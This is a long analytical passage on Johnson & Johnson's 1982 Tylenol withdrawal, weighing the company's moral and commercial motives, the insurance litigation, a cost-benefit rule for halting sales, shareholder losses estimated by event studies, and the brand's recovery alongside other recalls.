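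Congress dealt with tampering separately, in the Federal Anti-Tampering Act of 1983, which made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products, with a possible life sentence if someone died. The act gave the FBI jurisdiction over the Yonkers poisoning in 1986. According to HeinOnline, Stella Nickell was the first person convicted under it. She had put cyanide in Excedrin capsules, killing her husband and a stranger named Sue Snow, because she would collect more insurance if his death looked like random tampering. In 1988 a judge gave her two 90-year sentences.

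Neither measure gave the FDA the power to order a drug recall. When cyanide turned up in Tylenol again in 1986, the agency could warn people not to take the capsules, but the bans came from the states.

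## Why Johnson and Johnson chose to stop

Johnson and Johnson's executives said, often in the same interview, that they owed the withdrawal to the people who took Tylenol and that it was good for business. The company's admirers tend to stress the duty, while its critics tend to stress the business motive. There is evidence for both, and some of the best comes from a lawsuit that the company brought against its insurers and lost.

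### The Credo

In 1943 Robert Wood Johnson, the company's chairman and a member of its founding family, wrote a statement of its responsibilities, which the company calls Our Credo. He presented it to the board that December, a few months before the company first sold shares to the public. According to Johnson & Johnson, he originally called it "An Industrial Credo" because he thought all of American industry should adopt it.

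Johnson ranked the company's responsibilities, putting the people who use its products first, then its employees, then the communities where it works, and its stockholders last. The company has changed the wording since 1982, and the current text, Johnson & Johnson's *Our Credo*, begins with patients, doctors and nurses, but the order is the same. Taken literally, this ranking required the company to stop selling Tylenol capsules if they might kill someone, whatever that did to the year's profits.

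Johnson did not think of this as a sacrifice, though, because he expected stockholders to earn a fair return if the company kept to its principles. Kilmer House's *The Writing of Our Credo* quotes an earlier pamphlet in which he told other business leaders to put customers first and stockholders last, and appealed to industry's "enlightened self-interest." The company now describes the Credo as "a recipe for business success." An executive who believed this would have had little reason to ask whether he was acting out of duty or for profit.

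By the late 1970s, Burke worried that managers no longer took the Credo seriously. *What Was Volkswagen Thinking*, an Atlantic article available on Magzter, describes a meeting three years before the poisonings at which he told them to live by it or "tear it off the wall." They argued and decided to keep it. The article claims that the company's choices in 1982 "weren't really decisions," because they followed more or less automatically from that debate.

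The Credo explanation is hard to reconcile with what the company did that week. The Credo was the same on Thursday, when the company recalled one lot, as on Tuesday, when it recalled the capsules nationwide, so something else must explain the timing. Between the two recalls, it kept selling Extra-Strength capsules in most of the country despite the FDA's warning.

Some critics reject the whole story. PR Watch's *Crisis Management "Gold Standard" Actually Tinny* quotes James Lukaszewski, a public relations executive, who called the story a "fairy tale." PR Watch objects that Burke responded to news of the deaths by calling a staff meeting for the following Monday. This objection is overstated, since Burke put Collins in charge and sent him to McNeil on the first morning. But the critics are right that the wider recall came only after another poisoning.

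Burke's later account is more modest and easier to believe. In an interview for a 2004 book, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke*, he said that the Credo gave him "the ammunition I needed" to persuade shareholders and others to spend $100 million on the recall. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that some of his colleagues had advised against the recall. Managers who had chosen to keep the Credo three years earlier would have found it awkward to argue that stockholders should come first this time. The Credo therefore probably helped bring about the recall, but Burke could have used it to win the argument whatever his own motives were.

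### The business case

The most obvious commercial motive was to protect the parent company's name. The public had learned from news coverage that Johnson and Johnson owned Tylenol, and more deaths could also have hurt sales of its baby products and Band-Aids. Burke told Moore that the dilemma was how to protect the name without inciting the poisoner to attack the company's other products. The fear of inciting the poisoner was, if anything, a reason not to recall the capsules, as the FBI had argued.

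The company also wanted to sell Tylenol again. Barry wrote that it cleared the shelves partly so that it could quickly bring back a product the public would trust. Burke ruled out selling the same drug under a new name. Wayne Nelson, who had run McNeil before Collins, told Moore that Tylenol would still lead the market even if it won back only half its customers. One more death from the old unsealed bottles could have ruined a relaunch, so the company had good reason to get rid of them.

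Moore's sources said they never doubted that they would bring Tylenol back, but Burke said later that many people in the company had thought the brand was finished. If he was right, the company recalled Tylenol hoping for a recovery that many of his colleagues did not expect. The business case for the recall looks strong now because Tylenol regained its customers, but it must have looked much weaker that week.

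Johnson and Johnson could also afford the recall even if it didn't pay off. That alone doesn't explain the decision, but it removed one obstacle. The estimated $100 million cost was a little under 2% of the group's annual sales but about a quarter of Tylenol's. Burke said the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company.

Burke also said it had been hard to convince McNeil's people that the parent company did not care what it cost to fix the problem. Their reluctance makes sense, because they were responsible for one company, whose main product was about to lose much of its sales. Burke oversaw some 150 companies, several of which could suffer if the Johnson and Johnson name did, so the cost of a recall would have seemed smaller to him.

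One Wall Street observer was more cynical, telling TIME that the company's managers had been quick to cast themselves as "self-sacrificing servants of the people." He thought they had convinced customers that they owed the company help in saving Tylenol. This is a shrewd description of how the company used the recall afterward, but the managers may still have had decent reasons for ordering it, even if they later benefited from looking generous.

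### The suit against the insurers

Executives talking to magazines can choose how to present themselves. In *McNeilab v. North River*, Burke had to answer questions under oath.

McNeil sued nine insurers. One had insured it against interruptions to its business, and McNeil lost that part of the case in 1985. The other eight had sold Johnson and Johnson liability insurance, which pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. To make them pay for the recall, McNeil had to show that the recall was connected to legal liability.

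Burke testified that the company recalled Tylenol for both moral and business reasons. At a hearing in December 1985, Frederick Lacey, Barry's predecessor as judge in the case, asked the company's lawyer what catastrophe it had been trying to stop. The lawyer said an unknown number of further deaths, and called this the principal factor. Lacey pointed out that this was not apparent from the company's written submissions.

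Barry accepted the company's stated reasons for the recall, which helped to defeat its claim. The policy covered sums the company had to pay "by reason of" liability, and she read this to mean that liability had to cause the expense. She found that liability for the seven deaths had not caused the recall. The deaths had only shown the company that the Tylenol still on the shelves might be dangerous. By its own account, she wrote, the company had acted to prevent more deaths, to alleviate fear and, "less altruistically," to restore Tylenol to its leading position.

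Her finding concerned only liability for harm that had already happened. She did not decide whether anyone at Johnson and Johnson feared being sued over further deaths. She called a recall made for that reason a much harder case, which she did not need to settle, though she doubted that the policy would have covered it either.

Johnson and Johnson had reason to fear liability if it kept selling Tylenol. It admitted in its complaint and briefs that it would have been negligent, or grossly negligent, if it had left Tylenol on the market and someone else had died. Barry thought criminal liability might well have followed too. The company might also have had to pay for any further deaths itself, because courts often refuse to let insurance cover deliberate or reckless conduct. Barry cited a sugar manufacturer that knew some of its sugar was contaminated, failed to warn a customer and was refused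 coverage for the damage.

The case is useful but not decisive evidence of the company's motive. Barry ruled without a trial, and the insurers had no reason to challenge the company's moral motive, because it helped their side. The company's statements are somewhat credible because they weakened its own claim for about $100 million. But its lawyers were also arguing that the recall had spared the insurers from paying for more deaths, and a wish to save lives fitted that argument. By 1985 Johnson and Johnson also had a reputation for decency, which was probably worth more to it than the claim.

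The case gives firmer evidence that the executives expected the company itself to pay for a recall, since Johnson and Johnson had deliberately gone without recall insurance. In 1979 Frederick Molineux, its director of corporate insurance, told the executive committee that such coverage was available only at a prohibitive cost. Molineux already knew that someone might tamper with a product after it left the company's hands, though nobody at Burke's planning review could think of a threat to Tylenol. He chose not to insure against the business interruption that a recall would cause. One month before the recall, the company's broker offered it a related kind of coverage.

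According to McNeil, the recall took place before anyone had thought about insurance. This is plausible, since McNeil had told the board in its annual reports that it had no recall insurance. Burke and his colleagues therefore decided to spend the money believing that nobody would reimburse the company.

### Whether insurers should pay for prevention

McNeil's lawyers also argued more broadly that if an insurer pays for injuries but not for preventing them, a company has a reason to let them happen. Their main precedent was a 1960 Pennsylvania case. A contractor named Leebov was digging into a hillside when the ground began to slide and the porch of a house collapsed. He shored up the slope, and the court made his liability insurer pay for the work, partly because the insurer would have had to pay for any further damage.

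Some legal scholars had defended this result. A note in the Columbia Law Review in 1971 argued that a reasonable insurer, facing the full cost of an accident, would agree to pay for limiting it. Another argument was that a company that expects nobody to find out about a danger has little reason to spend its own money on removing it, so the promise of payment might persuade it to act. Marine insurance policies already usually include a clause that pays shipowners for trying to prevent a loss.

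Barry was not persuaded. Paying Johnson and Johnson would only have rewarded it for a recall it had already carried out, and other companies had paid much higher premiums for such coverage. If courts wrote it into every liability policy, everyone's premiums would rise. She also raised the problem of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. McNeil's reading would also have the insurer pay for prevention only after some harm had occurred, so an unscrupulous company would do better to wait for the first injury. She compared this to paying to repair a car's brakes only after they had failed and hurt someone.

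Above all, Barry thought companies already had enough reasons to act. A company that ignores a danger can lose its customers, face lawsuits and criminal charges, and suffer losses above its insurance limit. Johnson and Johnson had told the court that its moral reason was enough by itself, and that other companies in its position would do the same. Barry accepted this, and she doubted that a company could keep such a danger secret for long, because too many people would be involved in the decision.

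She was right about Johnson and Johnson, since insurance money cannot have influenced executives who did not expect any. But she generalized from a rich company whose problem was already on the television news every night. The argument for making insurers pay is much stronger for a small company that is short of cash and knows about a danger nobody else has noticed. Her confidence that most American companies would behave well in that position rested on little more than Johnson and Johnson's good opinion of them.

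### A rule for stopping

A simple rule can bring the moral and commercial reasons together. A company stops selling a product when

K + M < p(L + B) + E

The left side is the cost of stopping. K is the direct cost, such as buying back bottles, and M is the sales the company loses by stopping, beyond those it would have lost anyway. The right side is the cost of continuing. The chance of further harm is p, L is the legal liability that would follow, and B is the value the brand would lose. E is the weight managers give to harm to other people, apart from any effect on the company.

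The rule is a simplification. It assumes that stopping removes all the danger, which was not quite true of Tylenol because some people kept their capsules. It also expresses E in dollars, and few executives would admit to doing that.

If, for illustration, K is $100 million, L and B total $2.3 billion, and M and E are zero, stopping pays once p is greater than 100 divided by 2,300, or about 4%. A company that cared only about money should then withdraw its product even if it was 95% sure that nobody else would be hurt.

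The recall cost an estimated $100 million. Johnson and Johnson's stock market value fell by about $2.3 billion, according to *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (2009). That fall happened even though the company withdrew the capsules, so it is only a stand-in for what the company would have lost by leaving them on sale, which nobody knows.

B is large because customers were paying for a name they trusted, and economists call the value of that trust brand-name capital. *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) treats the Tylenol losses as support for the theory that brand names assure quality, since a company with a valuable name has a lot to lose if its product hurts people. Econlib's *Brand Names* adds that the market would punish the same company much less if it had no brand. If L and B together came to only $200 million, for example,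 the same $100 million recall would not be worth its cost until p passed 50%.

The rule also fits how the withdrawal grew. At the same cost per bottle, recalling the 93,400 bottles of the first lot would have cost about $300,000, which is worth paying if p is above roughly 0.01%. Capsules from that lot had already killed people, so the decision was easy. A national recall cost more than 300 times as much, and the company ordered one only after the strychnine in Oroville made poisoned bottles outside Chicago seem much more likely. The executives' decisions roughly match this calculation, though none of them described doing one like it.

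The news had also made stopping cheaper by lowering M. Tylenol's nonprescription products normally sold a little over $100 million a quarter, and capsules made up at most 40% of the line, so three months without capsules would have cost up to about $40 million in sales. Adding that to K raises the threshold from about 4% to about 6%. But if four out of five capsule buyers had already stopped buying, the withdrawal would have cost only another $8 million in sales, and the threshold would fall to just under 5%. In Chicago, M was effectively zero because the mayor had banned Tylenol.

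Demand had collapsed. Moore reports that sales of Tylenol products initially dropped 80%. Some of that drop was due to the recall, which left stores with no capsules to sell. But even if capsule sales fell to nothing, sales of the rest of the line must have dropped by about two-thirds, so people were also avoiding Tylenol they could still buy. In the company's first surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said they realized its maker was not responsible for the deaths, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules again, and half felt the same way about tablets.

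M could have been negative. If the old bottles were scaring people away from the whole brand, removing them would have increased later sales, and the recall might have paid for itself even if leaving them on shelves would have caused no more poisonings.

### When duty and profit agree

If Burke thought there was a 10% chance of another death, then on the illustrative figures, continuing to sell Tylenol would have cost the company an expected $230 million, compared with $100 million for stopping. A chairman who cared only about profit would therefore have ordered the same recall as one who cared only about saving lives, and outside observers could not have told which motive he had.

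The difference shows only when continuing is expected to cost the company less than a recall. If p were 2%, the expected loss from continuing would be $46 million. A company that still spent $100 million on a recall would be valuing the prevention of harm to others at $54 million at least.

Burke came closest to that situation on Monday, October 4. By his own account he was already arguing for a national recall, although the strychnine case was not yet public and the advice he was getting in Washington gave him a good excuse to wait. Both p and L therefore looked lower than they did a day later, so if duty ever made the difference, it was probably then. But Burke may have put the danger well above 4% even on Monday, he was also worried about the company's name, and he did not order the recall that day.

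His remark that the company did not care what it cost to fix the problem does not show his motive either. He may have meant that lives came before money, or that $100 million was small compared with what the company stood to lose. He may not have separated the two, since he believed that companies, like people, succeed in the long run by being trusted.

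## What the withdrawal cost and how Tylenol recovered

Writers on the Tylenol case often put the cost of the withdrawal at $100 million, but they use that number for two different things. One is the retail value of the 31 million bottles of capsules, which was more than $100 million. The other is Johnson & Johnson's estimate that the recall cost $100 million before taxes. Neither figure includes the sales Tylenol lost, the money the company later paid the victims' families, or the fall in the value of its shares, which was many times larger than either.

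### The recall bill

The two figures are close because the company spent most of the recall money on buying the bottles back and the rest on shipping, testing and destroying them. Behof (1982), who covered the company's November 11 news conference for the Chicago Sun-Times, wrote that the company had recalled and destroyed 22 million bottles, not 31 million. The smaller figure is probably the number of bottles the company got back or expected to get back. If so, customers had used up, thrown away or kept about 9 million others, and the recall cost roughly $4.50 for each bottle destroyed.

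The company took a $50 million after-tax charge against its third-quarter earnings. This is about half the original figure because the expense reduced the company's taxable profit, so the government in effect bore the other half. Earnings for the quarter fell to 51 cents a share, from 78 cents a year earlier. Moore attributes this drop of about a third to the recall costs, which makes sense because the poisonings came in the last days of the quarter and could hardly have affected that quarter's sales.

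### Lost sales

After an initial 80% drop in sales, Wall Street analysts expected the nonprescription line to sell 70% less than normal in the fourth quarter, a loss of at least $70 million in sales. The company did not strongly dispute this estimate. It had been expecting Tylenol sales of half a billion dollars in 1983, but some analysts thought sales would probably reach at most half of that. Together, these forecasts implied about $320 million in lost sales by the end of 1983, roughly three times the cost of the recall. The lost profit would have been smaller, since the company would have spent part of that money on making and selling the product.

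The withdrawal itself caused few of these losses, because frightened customers had already stopped buying. Some customers switched to Tylenol tablets, which cost the company much less than losing their business altogether. An Extra-Strength capsule from a jar of 100 sold for about 5½ cents, only a penny more than a tablet.

Other customers went to competitors. American Home Products began making Anacin-3 around the clock, and Bristol-Myers reported much higher demand for Datril. *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article, reports that after a short truce both companies ran advertising campaigns about safety and gained some ground. It also reports that stores' orders for Tylenol capsules fell only 25% in the two weeks after the deaths. That is hard to believe because the company was recalling every capsule in the country, and the 80% figure fits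 the market-share data much better.

### The families' lawsuit

The victims' families sued in 1983, arguing that McNeil should have known someone could tamper with its capsules. The case went to the Illinois Supreme Court twice before its trial date. On May 13, 1991, just before jury selection, the families' lawyers announced a settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Pill Poisoning* reported that McNeil admitted no liability and that the terms were confidential.

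Corboy & Demetrio's *Confidential Settlements Obtained for Families in Tylenol Packaging Cases* (1991), a statement issued that day, quotes Leonard Ring, one of the lawyers, calling the settlement "a business proposition." His colleague Philip Corboy said that funds set up by Johnson & Johnson would send at least eight children to college, and he praised the company for meeting its responsibility as it had in 1982. But Corboy had just settled with the company and had little reason to criticize it.

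The settlement amounts are secret, so nobody outside the case can work out the full cost of the poisonings. The settlement also left fault undecided. The lawyers had planned to call 40 to 50 witnesses, and a jury would have had to decide whether selling capsules in an unsealed bottle was negligent. The families had a serious argument, since the company's insurance director had recognized the risk of tampering by 1979. The public mostly regarded Johnson & Johnson as a victim of the crime, but the victims' families spent about eight years arguing that it was partly to blame.

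### What shareholders lost

Johnson & Johnson's shares closed at $46.13 the night before the news broke, according to Moore. They fell seven points, or about 15%, within a few days and then settled in the low 40s. On November 10 they closed at $45.75, and the next day, when the company presented its new packaging, at $47.13. Burke said that even the November 10 price was higher than the price on the day before the poisonings. It is slightly lower than Moore's figure, so the two may have been using different days, but the shares had clearly recovered in about six weeks.

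The economists who later studied the case nevertheless found an enormous loss. They used a method called an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had if the event had not happened. The usual way to estimate that is to look at how the share moved with the market in the months before:

expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

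Here b measures how strongly the share follows the market, and a is the part of the share's average return not explained by the market. Suppose b is 1, a is zero and the market rises 2% on a day when the share falls 5%. The abnormal return is then −7%. The estimated effect of the event is the sum of the abnormal returns over a chosen period, called the window.

The method works best when the window is short and nothing else important happens during it. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, lists both among the standard precautions. In a longer window, other news about the company can affect the price, and small errors in the expected return add up.

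Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain applied the method to the poisonings in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, first published in 1992. They estimated that Johnson and Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. This implies that the company was worth about $8 billion beforehand, with about 173 million shares at $46.13 each. A seven-point fall on that many shares comes to about $1.2 billion, a little over half of their estimate.

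The most likely reason for the gap is that share prices in general were rising quickly that October, in a rally that had begun in August. If the market's rise should have lifted Johnson and Johnson's shares by 14%, and they instead fell 15%, the abnormal return would be −29%. The company's own record may have added to the effect, because its shares had roughly doubled in two years and a model based on that period would have predicted further gains.

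Burke and the economists could therefore both be right. A shareholder who kept the stock until November had lost almost nothing in dollars but had missed most of what the same money would have earned elsewhere in the market. The 29% is less certain than the seven points because it depends on the period measured and on how well Johnson & Johnson's stock would otherwise have kept up with the rally.

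Neither figure measures the cost of the withdrawal itself. Investors learned of the strychnine in California and the national recall on the same day, so their reactions to the two are mixed together. Some may have welcomed the recall, in which case the shares would have fallen further without it.

### The value of the name

Mitchell found that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders lost far more than either the direct costs of the poisonings or problems shared by all painkiller makers could explain. He attributed the difference to lost brand-name capital.

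The recall cost $100 million, and analysts expected Tylenol to lose $320 million in sales by the end of 1983. Subtracting both from the $2.31 billion estimate leaves almost $1.9 billion, and the lost profit would have been smaller than the lost sales. Investors must have expected much of the damage to come later, from customers who would never return or would no longer pay extra for the name.

The theory behind this comes from the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. Maloney (1999), a Clemson University economist who has worked with Mitchell, explains it in the lecture notes *Brand Names*. Customers often cannot check a product's quality before they buy it, so they pay more for a name they trust. A company could save money by secretly selling them something worse, but it would later lose that extra income. As long as the income is worth more than the saving, the company has a reason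 to maintain quality. Tylenol fits the theory well because it was the most expensive brand of acetaminophen, a drug any company could make.

But Johnson and Johnson had not lowered its quality. Maloney and Mitchell also studied airline crashes, and found that investors punished airlines for crashes that were arguably their fault but reacted little or not at all to the others. On that evidence, a crime committed in Chicago stores should have cost Johnson and Johnson very little. The likely difference is that passengers learn almost nothing about their next flight from a crash the airline could not have prevented, whereas customers learned from the poisonings that anyone could open a capsule. The poisonings also probably gave other people the idea of tampering with capsules. Maloney concedes that nobody knows whether customers saw the tampering as a failure of the company's quality.

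The aftermath of later painkiller poisonings better supported Mitchell's explanation. Only the 1986 Tylenol case led to significant losses for shareholders, and the other brands had much less trust to lose.

The amount is still suspiciously large. Tylenol earned between 15% and 20% of Johnson and Johnson's profits, and the same share of an $8 billion company is $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. Shareholders therefore seem to have lost more than the whole brand was worth. Investors may have valued Tylenol's profits more highly than the company's other profits because the brand was growing so quickly. They may also have worried about baby powder and Band-Aids, as Burke did, or the estimate may be too high.

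*Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), a Virginia Tech thesis, reworks Mitchell's analysis by comparing his result with the cost of building the brand and with changes in its income, among other things. It concludes that these approaches tend to measure the lost brand value more accurately. There is good evidence of a large loss of brand-name capital, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the method.

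### The losses of other drug companies

Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain also looked at 28 other drug companies, which lost an average of $310 million each, or about $8.68 billion in total. Their shares fell during the proceedings that led to the new packaging rules, not around the time of the poisonings, so the study attributes the losses to regulation. If this is right, expected regulation cost the 28 companies together almost four times what Johnson and Johnson lost.

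That is hard to reconcile with the price of the packaging. Burke said in November 1982 that Tylenol's new seals would cost an estimated 2.4 cents a package. At that price, $8.68 billion would pay for seals on about 360 billion packages. Even if investors counted all future costs, discounted at 10% a year, the 28 companies would have needed to sell around 36 billion packages a year, or more than 150 for every person in the United States.

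New machinery and unsold stock would have added to the industry's costs, and investors may have feared stricter rules than the ones they got. It is at least as likely that drug shares lagged behind the market that autumn for other reasons. The study was based on a clear set of dates, but the packaging rule alone probably did not cost the industry anything like $8.68 billion.

The comparison does support Mitchell on one point, that most of Johnson & Johnson's loss clearly came from its own situation. Johnson & Johnson lost more than seven times as much as the average company in the group, and at a different time. The ratio is only rough because the companies varied in size.

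### The relaunch

By the second weekend after the deaths, Burke had turned to rebuilding the brand. He had Young & Rubicam, the company's oldest advertising agency, survey the public. The first results showed that most Tylenol users did not blame the maker but still did not expect to buy the capsules again. Frequent users were much more willing to return than occasional ones, so the company decided to concentrate on its old customers and not seek new ones for a year or two.

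Deciding when to bring the capsules back was difficult. If they returned while people were still frightened, they might sit unsold, but every week of delay gave competitors more time to win over Tylenol's customers. The surveys did not settle the matter. Chiesa, McNeil's president, complained that they measured attitudes, not behavior, and he thought the only real test was to put the product back in stores.

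At the end of October, before the new packages were ready, Burke sent 2,259 salespeople from all of Johnson and Johnson's American subsidiaries to ask doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. McNeil had done much the same when it began selling the drug without a prescription. According to TIME, the salespeople had made a million visits by the end of the year, or about ten each per working day, which is demanding but possible.

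Burke presented the new package on November 11, speaking by closed-circuit television to reporters in 29 cities. The box had glued flaps that a customer had to tear open. A tight plastic seal covered the cap and neck of the bottle, and a foil seal covered its mouth. Labels warned people not to take the capsules if any seal was broken. The company promised not to raise its prices to pay for the packaging or the recall.

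The company also offered to replace any capsules that customers had thrown away, without proof of purchase, and distributed coupons worth $2.50 toward any Tylenol product. TIME put the number of coupons at 80 million. The recalled bottles had an average retail price of a little over $3, so a coupon would have covered most of the price of one. If customers had used all the coupons, the company would have given away $200 million. Burke expected the coupons and replacements together to cost between $30 million and $40 million, so he expected customers to use no more than about one coupon in five.

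Burke called restoring Tylenol "a moral imperative as well as good business," the same mix of reasons he gave for withdrawing it. He appeared on the television programs *Donahue* and *60 Minutes*. The company's advertisements were restrained. Collins told Moore that after a tragedy the company could not "come riding in on elephants, blowing horns." In one advertisement, a woman recalled first taking Tylenol in the hospital after her son was born.

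TIME reported that the capsules began returning to stores after ten weeks, and the company expected most stores to have them by January 1. Chicago's ban on all Tylenol products was still in force when Burke presented the new package. Collins planned to show the package to Mayor Byrne and ask her to lift the ban.

### How far Tylenol recovered

Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, and by October 1983 it was back to nearly 29%, according to TIME. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) gives 37% as the starting share and 30% a year later. By either account, Tylenol was back to about four-fifths of its old share. Joseph Riccardo of the investment bank Bear Stearns called it "a miracle," because the shrewdest people in advertising had expected the name never to recover.

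Part of the fall in Tylenol's market share came from the missing capsules rather than from lost trust. Capsules made up 35% to 40% of the Tylenol line, so removing them would have reduced a 35% share to between 21% and 23% even if everything else had sold as usual. That accounts for up to half of the decline, and the company could reverse some of it simply by restocking the shelves.

Tylenol's published market shares cover only three points: just before the deaths, the low point and a year later. Neither TIME nor Retail Brew gives monthly figures, which would show whether customers returned quickly when the coupons came out or gradually as the fear faded.

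Tylenol's dollar sales may have recovered more fully than its market share. Moore valued the whole painkiller market at $1 billion in 1982, and TIME valued it at $1.2 billion a year later. If both estimates are right, Tylenol's annual sales were about $350 million at each date.

But the company had been expecting rapid growth. In early 1986, the Los Angeles Times estimated Tylenol's annual sales at $525 million, only slightly more than the $500 million expected for 1983. The poisonings therefore seem to have set the brand back by two or three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride* noted that Johnson & Johnson also grew more slowly after 1982, but a company with some 150 subsidiaries could have slowed for many other reasons.

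### What brought the customers back

Surveys suggest that the withdrawal was not enough by itself to bring customers back, though its admirers usually credit it for Tylenol's recovery. Burke ordered the surveys after the national recall, when customers already knew about it, and most Tylenol users still said they probably would not buy the capsules again. Tablet sales were also badly down. If people had wanted only a sign that the company would act responsibly, many would have come back in October.

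The withdrawal may still have made the recovery possible. It took poisoned bottles out of circulation, and no one else died from Tylenol while the company tried to win back customers. It also gave customers a reason to believe the company when it said the new capsules were safe.

It also helped that the company had not caused the deaths. A foil seal could not have won customers back if the manufacturer had put the cyanide in the capsules itself. But sales still collapsed at first, because most of the customers who were afraid of the capsules did not blame the company but worried about what might be in the next bottle.

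The new packaging addressed that fear directly. In a later company survey, 75% of regular Tylenol customers said they would buy it in a tamper-resistant container, and Burke cited this result as a reason for going ahead. The earlier survey had asked a broader group a different question, so comparing the two doesn't show how many doubters the seals won over. People also tend to say they will buy a product more readily than they actually buy it. Still, the seals are the best explanation for why customers who had been afraid of capsules in October were willing to buy them again.

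Sealed packages cannot explain why people chose Tylenol. A federal rule soon required every competitor to use them too, and a shopper who wanted safe acetaminophen could buy Anacin-3 or Datril, usually for less. Johnson and Johnson spent heavily to give customers a reason to come back to its brand. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the publicity campaign at more than $100 million. TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*, from 1986, estimated that the company spent $300 million on the recall and the promotion together, which leaves about $200 million for the promotion after subtracting the cost of the recall.

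Maloney makes a stronger claim, that a year of advertising cost about as much as shareholders had lost. This cannot be right if they lost anything like $2.31 billion, because the advertising would then have cost several times Tylenol's annual sales. His argument that the brand did not recover for free is more convincing.

Loyal customers were probably as important as the money. Many people had first taken Tylenol on a doctor's advice and had used it for years without trouble. Mark Moriarty, a marketing professor at Purdue University, told The Christian Science Monitor that people weigh a setback against their good experiences and that there is "a lot of inertia" in what they buy. By contrast, 80% of people who did not use Tylenol regularly told the company's researchers that they had little interest in ever using it. If three-quarters of its old customers had returned and nobody else had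 joined them, a brand with a 35% share would have ended up at about 26%. Tylenol reached nearly 29%, so the company may have won back most of its regular users without persuading many others.

No comparison exists that would separate these causes. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the capsules nationwide, so no American cities kept selling the old bottles while the company introduced the same seals, coupons and advertisements. Also, no rival brand of the same size went through the same poisonings and refused to withdraw. If the company had recalled the capsules only around Chicago, Tylenol might have recovered just as well, provided nobody else was poisoned, or it might have disappeared after one more death.

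Most likely, the seals and the promotion brought customers back to a brand they already liked, and the withdrawal kept the situation from getting worse in the meantime. Burke could not have known in October 1982 that this would work. Tylenol's market share had fallen by four-fifths. Many outside marketing experts doubted that the brand could fully recover, and the first surveys gave them good reason.

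## Whether other withdrawals follow the same pattern

Tylenol won back most of its market within a year, and people who teach the case usually conclude that a company gains by halting a product early and that a responsible company can be expected to do it again. A single success is weak support for either conclusion, partly because textbooks seldom cover companies that withdrew a product promptly and lost the brand anyway. Economists have tested the first conclusion on large samples of recalls, mostly of drugs and cars. The second is harder to test with statistics, but four later scares, two of them involving Johnson and Johnson, provide some evidence.

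### What a recall costs shareholders

The best-known estimate comes from Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. An earlier version, in the proceedings of the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), lists every drug recall they used. They collected 32 recalls of drugs and medical devices from 1974 to 1982 and compared the performance of each maker's shares with the market over the ten trading days around the first public news. The average maker lost 6.1% of its value. Direct costs, such as destroying the recalled products, came to about 0.5%, so shareholders lost nearly twelve times what the recall itself cost.

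Tylenol was one of the 32. Johnson and Johnson's shares lost 15.9% against direct costs of 1.35%, again a ratio of about twelve. (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain later estimated the loss at 29%.) The loss was one of the largest in the sample, but ordinary in proportion to the direct cost. In those ten days, at least, investors do not seem to have given Johnson and Johnson special credit for its behavior. Procter and Gamble lost less over Rely, 5.3% against direct costs of 2.5%, even though the evidence there was against the product itself. Tylenol probably mattered much more to Johnson and Johnson's profits than Rely did to Procter and Gamble's.

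Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that losses on this scale must strongly discourage companies from making defective drugs. They cautiously suspected that shareholders were losing more than the defects cost society. They could check this properly in only one case, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A. H. Robins and implicated in the deaths of some users. Robins lost around $150 million in market value when the news came out in 1974. They estimated its liability costs at $38 million in 1974 money, based on its legal expenses up to 1982 and a projection for the next five years. Investors therefore seemed to have overreacted.

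Investors had reacted far too little. Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985 because of the claims against it, and the fund later set up for injured women held more than $2 billion. A fall in share price over the first few days reflects what investors expect at the time, and they can be badly wrong about a danger that takes years to emerge.

The results for cars are weaker. Jarrell and Peltzman also studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981, and found an average loss of 1.6%, rising to 2.5% for the 63 recalls after 1974. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined those 63 in a paper with the same main title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They corrected the data and removed overlapping recalls, because car recalls are so frequent that the days around one can include another, and then nobody can tell which moved the share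 price. The average loss among the remaining 29 was 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

That account of their work comes from *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that repeated the test on 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles. Stephan found no average effect in any of the five periods he tried. He suggests that investors now expect car recalls and have already priced them in. If they think there is a 10% chance of a recall that would cost a company $100 million, its share price already reflects $10 million of the loss, and the announcement should take off only the other $90 million. If a carmaker recalls something every few months, its share price already reflects much more of the loss.

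This challenge does not affect the drug results. No drug company in the sample had more than two recalls in about eight years, so each one came as a surprise. Tylenol was clearly closer to these recalls than to a routine recall of faulty door latches. The safest reading is that a rare recall of a trusted medicine is very expensive for shareholders, while an ordinary car recall has little measurable cost to them.

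Rivals do not reliably gain from a recall either. Other drug companies lost about 1.2% on average in Jarrell and Peltzman's sample. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports that rivals' shares rose briefly after the announcement. A recall can send customers to competitors, as it did to Anacin-3 and Datril in 1982, or make them doubt the whole category.

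### When the recall is the news

A loss of twelve times the direct cost gives a company good reason to avoid making a dangerous product, and also to keep quiet about one already on sale. Jarrell and Peltzman were interested in the first effect, but the second matters more for voluntary withdrawals.

The rule for stopping given earlier left this out, because in the Tylenol case the public already knew about the danger. When only the company knows, the recall itself reveals the danger, and the cost of stopping needs another term, D, for the value lost through the revelation:

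K + M + D < p(L + B) + E

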